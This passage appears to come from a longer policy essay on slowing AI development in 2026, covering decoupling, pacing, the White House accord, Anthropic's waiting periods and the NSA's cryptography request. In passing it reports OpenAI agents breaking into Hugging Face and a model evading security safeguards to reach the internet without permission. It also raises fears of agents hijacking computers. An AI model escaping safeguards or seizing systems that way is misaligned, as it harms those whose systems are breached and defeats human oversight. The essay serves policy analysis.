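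Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before it proceeds. This is in some ways closer to a coordinated pause than the old promise was, and "societal problems" could include unsettled questions about values. But his statement includes no trigger for such a period and does not bind OpenAI to stop.

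### Compared with a pause

The main attraction of decoupling is that Alice can begin alone. Bob cannot undermine it by refusing to join, and she does not have to trust him or inspect his data centres. However, many of the other difficulties of a pause recur in a different form.

| | Coordinated pause | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree before it starts | All serious rivals | Nobody |
| What each party must check | Rivals' chips, data centres and research | Its own AI systems |
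| Whether AI must already be trustworthy | No | Yes |
| Balance of power while people deliberate | Fixed only in the activities that stop | Can shift at full speed |
| Persuasion | Continues with existing systems | Continues with better and better systems |
| How it ends | Competition resumes, by agreement or by defection | Each person finishes when ready |

Alice may struggle to check even her own AI system, because she probably did not build it. If she bought it from a company, she has to trust that the company did not secretly make it loyal to somebody else. She could not detect such a loyalty by counting chips or reading power meters. Under any pact against manipulation, she would again need to check on Bob as well, and the evidence would be in private conversations.

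Decoupling also lets the race continue. In the worked game, both sides did worse when both raced than when both paused. Alice and Bob might accept that loss in exchange for unlimited time to think. But a catastrophe would end their deliberation, and staying out of the competition themselves does not reduce that risk while their AI systems compete at full speed.

Even if AI systems compete while people deliberate, space settlement can make a pause necessary again. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 post pointed out that efficient competitors would launch ships as early as possible, and some would travel too far apart to communicate again. People still deliberating on Earth could find that others had already taken what they were discussing. Christiano replied that he expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space, but did not know whether the wait would be long enough for ordinary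 people's deliberation to matter. His tentative best guess was that people would finish deliberating at different times over years or decades, protected by agreements that others had reached quickly beforehand. Someone would still have to negotiate and enforce those agreements.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that people may need a pause for safety before they can have AI systems fit to compete on their behalf. Decoupling can begin only once AI systems are trustworthy, and the race to build them leaves companies less time to make them trustworthy. Constantin reports that in November 2026 Christiano said of AI companies' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now".

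## Slower, conditional and narrower forms of restraint

Few people who run AI companies go as far as Christiano. Most of those who wanted restraint in 2026 asked the industry to slow down, to meet conditions before each new step, or to hold back one dangerous kind of work. Rivals can accept such measures more easily than a pause because each company has less to lose. But these measures leave people less time to think than a pause would, and don't by themselves give anyone a way to use that time.

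### How pacing differs from a pause

Pacing means limiting the speed of AI progress without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that companies keep training new models but take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. The pace would therefore depend on how well the safety work was going rather than on a date in a treaty.

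Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing AI development to flattening a curve. Society lets AI advance quickly while institutions are coping and slows it when they are not. He thinks a pause would be a blunder, because the world might have to resume from a worse position. Pacing also avoids the sudden restart that could follow a pause.

But with pacing, Alice's and Bob's chances of winning keep changing while they bargain. Suppose that at full speed Alice's chance would rise from 50 to 71 percent in one year, at which point she would stop accepting an equal split. At half speed they would have two years to reach an agreement, while a pause would give them as long as it held.

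Leicht's main complaint is that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver, and opponents can accuse them of wanting things they do not want. The proposals did become more specific as the year went on.

### From a statement to an accord

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

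According to the statement, society may need more time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The statement does not mention deliberation about values among these reasons, though some signatories came closer to it in their personal comments. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the company Inherent, wrote that people need time to understand how society changes when many of them use advanced AI together.

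Amodei did ask for slower progress, on September 12. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking other people's computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps:

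1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second needs its competitors and the third needs China.

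Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little by studying them. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research now could greatly reduce the danger. This is reasonable for alignment, but it does not apply to values, because people in 2023 could already have discussed what they wanted from AI. Amodei added that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that pacing would allow more time for "the necessary public deliberations", but none of his three steps sets up a way to hold them.

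The heads of rival laboratories and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported him within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

On September 29, President Trump, Amodei, Huang and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

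1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*), but it has no legal force. The United States therefore kept to self-regulation, as Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers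 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may go, which is why Huang could sign it less than three weeks after opposing a slowdown. It doesn't directly give societies more time to deliberate, but it could make a later speed limit easier to enforce, since somebody inside each company would have to check that the company was keeping to it.

On December 4 the White House said US tech companies had committed to setting minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027, and to hiring external auditors, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). How well this works depends on the auditors. In *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai asks who does the auditing. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer,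 but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

### Five principles for a law

At the end of November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would be based on five principles.

| Principle | How it would work | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents | Small, unless it finds a problem |
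| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use | None, unless the government blocks something |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly an employee's access check that safety practices are adequate and that the company follows them | None directly |
| Speed limit | A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Slows each new generation |
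| Pacing the frontier | The government stops models from passing certain capability thresholds until safety and security have caught up | Could halt progress for as long as safety lags |

Embedded evaluators would work somewhat like the government supervisors who sit inside large banks. The speed limit probably needs them, because an evaluator who works at the company and has access to its systems might notice that a team had started using a new model a week early, while an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared for the visit. The banking precedent is mixed, because US regulators had examiners stationed in the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. The public may also learn much less than the evaluators do, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

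The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, which Amodei regards as a matter of degree. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. At the other, AI systems could run the whole process without any human taking part or understanding it. He thinks any company would be unwise to attempt that. He suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

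A company that waits *w* days to use a new model is set back by less than *w* days, because its research continues with the older model. If research runs at speed *a* with the old model and *b* with the new one, the wait sets the company back *w*(1 − *a*/*b*) days. The speeds in this table are invented, and are given as multiples of the speed of research without AI.

| Effect of the new model on research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
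|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 2 to 3 | 5 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| Raises it from 2 to 10 | 11 days lost | 48 days lost | 72 days lost |

The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model is a big improvement, which is when a speed limit matters most. Companies would have a reason to release many small improvements, each too minor to trigger a wait, so a law would have to add these up.

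The fifth principle could allow the most time for deliberation, because it has no fixed end. But the government would have to judge when safety and security had caught up, and it would then lift the restriction whether or not anyone had decided what the new systems should be for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. He expects disputes over blocking models to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would still give the government the power to block them, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own risks fairly.

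Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could set stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also supports Amodei's view that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A federal floor would help deliberation somewhat, because fifty state legislatures, as well as Congress, would be free to debate the subject.

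### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

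The company used the time mostly for security. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff were moving to safety work and quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". According to Amodei, the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

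In September, OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The two leading American laboratories thus both held back some work that autumn without a contract between them.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's rise in a volatile share is weak evidence about what a pause would cost. Investors may simply have expected the delay to make little difference.

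Lifland's estimates suggest they would have been right. He used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to work out how much later two milestones would arrive.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

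In the same model, the six-week delay to one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the run starts later but with better methods. All these figures are the middle of a wide range. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement.

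### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

In the same November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason counts against a pause that leaves China out, but is much weaker against the joint, verified pause that Anthropic offered to join in June. The second applies to any delay, including the ones Amodei supports, so it is a reason to keep a pause short but not necessarily to refuse one. The third may reassure people who fear an accident, but it does not rebut the case for pausing to deliberate.

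### Who should set the pace, and how slow it should be

Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he objects to letting the industry police itself. He would take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". He especially objects to relying on Amodei because his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares.

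Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, since they would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period and let the government block models. But until Congress passes a law, each company decides what to slow down, for how long, and when to resume. Karpf's objection matters even more for values than for safety, because an engineer may know better than the public whether a model is secure but has no special authority over how fast people's lives should change.

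White House opponents of slowing down mostly argue that the United States must beat China. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's reply that the country can take reasonable precautions because it is ahead, and that it has other ways to slow China, such as tighter controls on chips. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. His reply therefore supports months of caution, but not years.

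Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, answers accelerationists on their own terms by adapting a military saying, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An industry that avoids disasters may well advance further than one that hurries into them. Italians, for example, voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy had closed all its nuclear stations by 1990.

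Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Häggström compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been fairer. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the capabilities he fears. Even if every 14-day wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six of them would add only 12 weeks.

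Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary steps, a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Under this strategy, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and rivals copy it to avoid losing candidates. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies accelerating the race.

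Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is too short to allow this. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume, but no faster than it needs to stay ahead.

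This plan would use up part of the lead before China had agreed to anything. New START took the United States and Russia about a year to negotiate, even though they had decades of practice at arms control. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, American negotiators might have to give up before they were close to a treaty.

Small voluntary steps can still be useful while governments are unwilling to try anything larger. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly as practice. If companies keep to it and evaluators can confirm that they did, each company will have more reason to trust the others to keep to a longer one.

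### A pause on one kind of research

In early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, made a much narrower request. According to a New York Times report summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), it asked the two companies to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages, and had told the government.

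In the December 5 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, but this is a small example of rivals holding back together. It was probably easier than a pause on frontier AI because neither company's business depends on publishing ways to break codes.

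Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) against slowing the research. She wanted the companies to disclose their discoveries carefully, but thought nobody could assume these discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

A case from cryptography supports her argument. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a method of encryption, which the agency kept secret. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently invented the same method four years later and published it.

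Her argument is stronger for cryptography than it would be for frontier AI, because a flaw in a code exists whether or not anyone looks for it, while a dangerous AI system does not exist until somebody builds it. If researchers stop looking for flaws, everyone is left relying on a code that someone else may learn to break.

Restricting access to the findings gives engineers time to replace weak codes, which can be slow. In 2022 the US government gave itself until 2035 to move its systems to codes that could withstand quantum computers. Restricting access gives the public little time to deliberate, because people cannot debate findings they are not allowed to see. They could still debate the rules, such as how long a company may keep a flaw secret and whom it must tell. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws it knows about, but officials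 from the agencies involved make those decisions in private. The NSA's proposal would have kept this research within an even smaller group.

### Who would use the time

In a poll published on October 8, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The results suggest that people would be interested in a public process, but they don't show what people would give up for a slower pace or what they would do with the time.

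Past deliberations give some idea of what could fit into the extra time that pacing might provide. The first two rows use Lifland's estimates for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Source of the delay | Time gained | A process of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 4 weeks | A short public comment period on a US federal rule |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | The Irish Citizens' Assembly's five weekends on abortion, spread over about five months |
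| Using up the American lead over China | 6 to 12 months | The halt to DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, while residents reviewed them, about seven months |
| The delay Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | Ireland's path from the assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum, 18 months |

Each of these processes dealt with one fairly specific question in one city or country. Ireland also needed about three months to set up its assembly before it first met. Pacing provides extra months, but AI development continues during them. By the time an assembly reported, companies might already have replaced the AI systems it described.

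Amodei acknowledges this mismatch in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Slowing AI down narrows the gap, but institutions would also have to start work before the extra time began.

*The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei published by the Toda Peace Institute, calls for a dedicated process at the UN General Assembly, before the next major leap in capability, on how to verify what frontier AI developers are doing. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting the standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any one alliance would certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

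This would give a voice to many countries that the White House accord and MIRI's proposed council leave out. But the discussions would be between governments, and mainly about testing and enforcement. The accord's regular meetings are narrower still, since only the companies attend and they discuss safety standards.

The waiting period could give the public a small role. US agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a comment period would fit within a 60- to 90-day wait. Amodei's five principles don't require a comment period, but Congress could make the responsible agency hold hearings and publish its reasons before deciding whether to extend a wait. People would be commenting on one model at a time, usually on whether it was safe, so the agency would need to ask them separately what they wanted AI to do.
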